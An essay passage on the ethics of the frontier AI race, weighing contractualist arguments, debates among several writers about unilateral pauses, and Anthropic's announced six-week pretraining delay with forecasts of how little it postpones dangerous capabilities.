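Suppose four companies are racing and the total risk is 18%. If any one of them left, the others would carry on without its safety research, and the risk would rise to 20%. If all four waited until researchers knew more, the risk would fall to 5%. Each company can truthfully say that it lowers the risk by two percentage points, but together they raise it by 13 points compared with waiting. The principle permits all four to continue.

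Leo could reasonably reject that principle. He would be much safer under one that required developers to wait if enough others did, and to help persuade the others to wait. The companies would lose some profit, which is a far weaker complaint than his. Ruth has a stronger one, because she may die while they wait. But she would have to argue that the benefits justify the risk, and a developer who had shown that would not need to argue that someone else would build it anyway.

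The industry's history fits this pattern. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and Musk started xAI although he would have preferred a pause. All of them may have been sincere, but their decisions added more companies to the race.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) without mentioning contractualism. He thinks we should treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A plan that begins with "we are the good guys, so we should accelerate" fails this test because people on every side believe they are the good guys.

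The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, pause together on the brink of superintelligence, and use up their lead on alignment research. He thinks that telling only careful companies to stop would ruin this second plan. Mowshowitz (2026), replying in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with most of the essay but accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, and that much of our chance of surviving depends on what companies do without one.

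Alexander compares the careful companies to Ukraine and to countries that keep nuclear weapons while their enemies have them. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Pace instead compares them to an imagined militia in Mexico. Drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens raises the militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

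Pace's analogy is closer to AI development in one respect, because Ukraine's army doesn't endanger all of humanity to defend Ukraine. But the government in his analogy can stop both groups, and no government can yet stop every AI developer. Alexander's analogies better show why a careful company might hesitate to stop when nobody will stop the others.

That hesitation matters to a contractualist too. In the example of the four companies, Leo's risk would rise from 18% to 20% if one company stopped alone, so he could also reject a principle that always required a company to stop. A principle has to work in a world where some people ignore it. The best one would probably let a company take part while others refuse to wait, but require it to do what it can to get everyone to wait.

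This changes who can justify the risk to Leo. A single company can tell him that he would be in more danger if it stopped alone, and if that is true, it is a good answer to his complaint about that company, but not to his complaint about the race. No company can justify the 13 extra points by pointing to the other three, because each of them could do the same. Only the four together, or a government that could have stopped them all, could explain to Leo why the companies didn't wait.

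### Pausing first

A company can also pause without committing to a permanent stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company announce a pause in its capability research and move the staff to alignment and product work. If the other companies don't follow, it resumes training. This would test the assumption that the others would go ahead anyway. A short pause might shrink the company's lead, but it would not let a reckless rival win the race.

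Irving admits that a conditional pause is not simply easier to ask for. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever their competitors do. This is hard to dispute if stopping would delay the catastrophe. People who disagree with him mostly fear that a less careful company would cause it instead, and perhaps no later.

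### Six weeks and three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams advancing frontier capabilities to projects such as alignment.

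Anthropic is delaying one training run, but its other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only two or three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

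| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Waiting 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimate) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

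Both estimates come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Three days is less than 1% of a year, and even a 60-day wait for everyone would fall well short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is not nearly that far ahead of China, so he concludes that taking those years would probably require an international agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that its offer of an agreement was serious. If China refused, he would continue as slowly as he could without losing to China.

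The estimate of two or three days concerns only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, so a model with better security and alignment might be safer even if it came out on the same day. If superintelligence could save the 170,000 people who die each day, a three-day delay might result in about 510,000 deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile for people now alive if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16,000.

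The estimate also doesn't show that a company would achieve nothing by stopping. Anthropic postponed one stage of training for one model, so we can't tell from this what would happen if it halted all its capability research and asked its rivals to do the same.

### What a company would have to do

A developer that justifies its work by pointing to its rivals should at least be able to show that it lowers the total risk. Anthropic can't show this directly, because nobody can observe a world without it, and a company that profits from taking part is a poor judge of whether it should. It therefore needs to disclose enough for other people to check. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. This is progress, although the public still can't see much of the evidence METR found most informative. People outside the company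 also can't easily judge the six-week delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have used the time for other work anyway.

The company should also support limits that bind everyone, including itself, because such limits could remove the need for its excuse that someone else would build the technology anyway. Amodei has proposed a law that would require independent testing and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These proposals would do much more than ask other companies to be careful, but Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he does not support the kind of restraint that Carlsmith thinks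 a wiser world would impose.

While there are no such limits, a developer should go no faster than it needs to. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It has accepted a delay that its competitors did not force on it, but Häggström complains that it won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait without guarantees that its rivals will do the same. Insisting on guarantees may be reasonable if Anthropic would otherwise lose its lead to a more reckless company, but not if its rivals would wait too or are no more dangerous than Anthropic.

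Finally, the company has to be ready to stop. The argument about rivals never requires this by itself. If a company thought its own system had a 90% chance of killing everyone and its rival's had a 95% chance, the argument would still justify going ahead. At that level of risk, the company would probably do more good by refusing and publicly explaining why, since governments would be more likely to act if a leading developer had stopped.

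Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say there what evidence would change the company's mind. OpenAI, which is still competing with Anthropic, made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and would help it instead.

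Stopping would also be very expensive. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days before Amodei announced a delay in training its latest model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Carlsmith is wary of any argument for Anthropic that depends on its doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out if that became the right choice. Its founders hold enough votes that public shareholders could not force them to continue, so if the founders don't stop when they should, they can't blame the shareholders.
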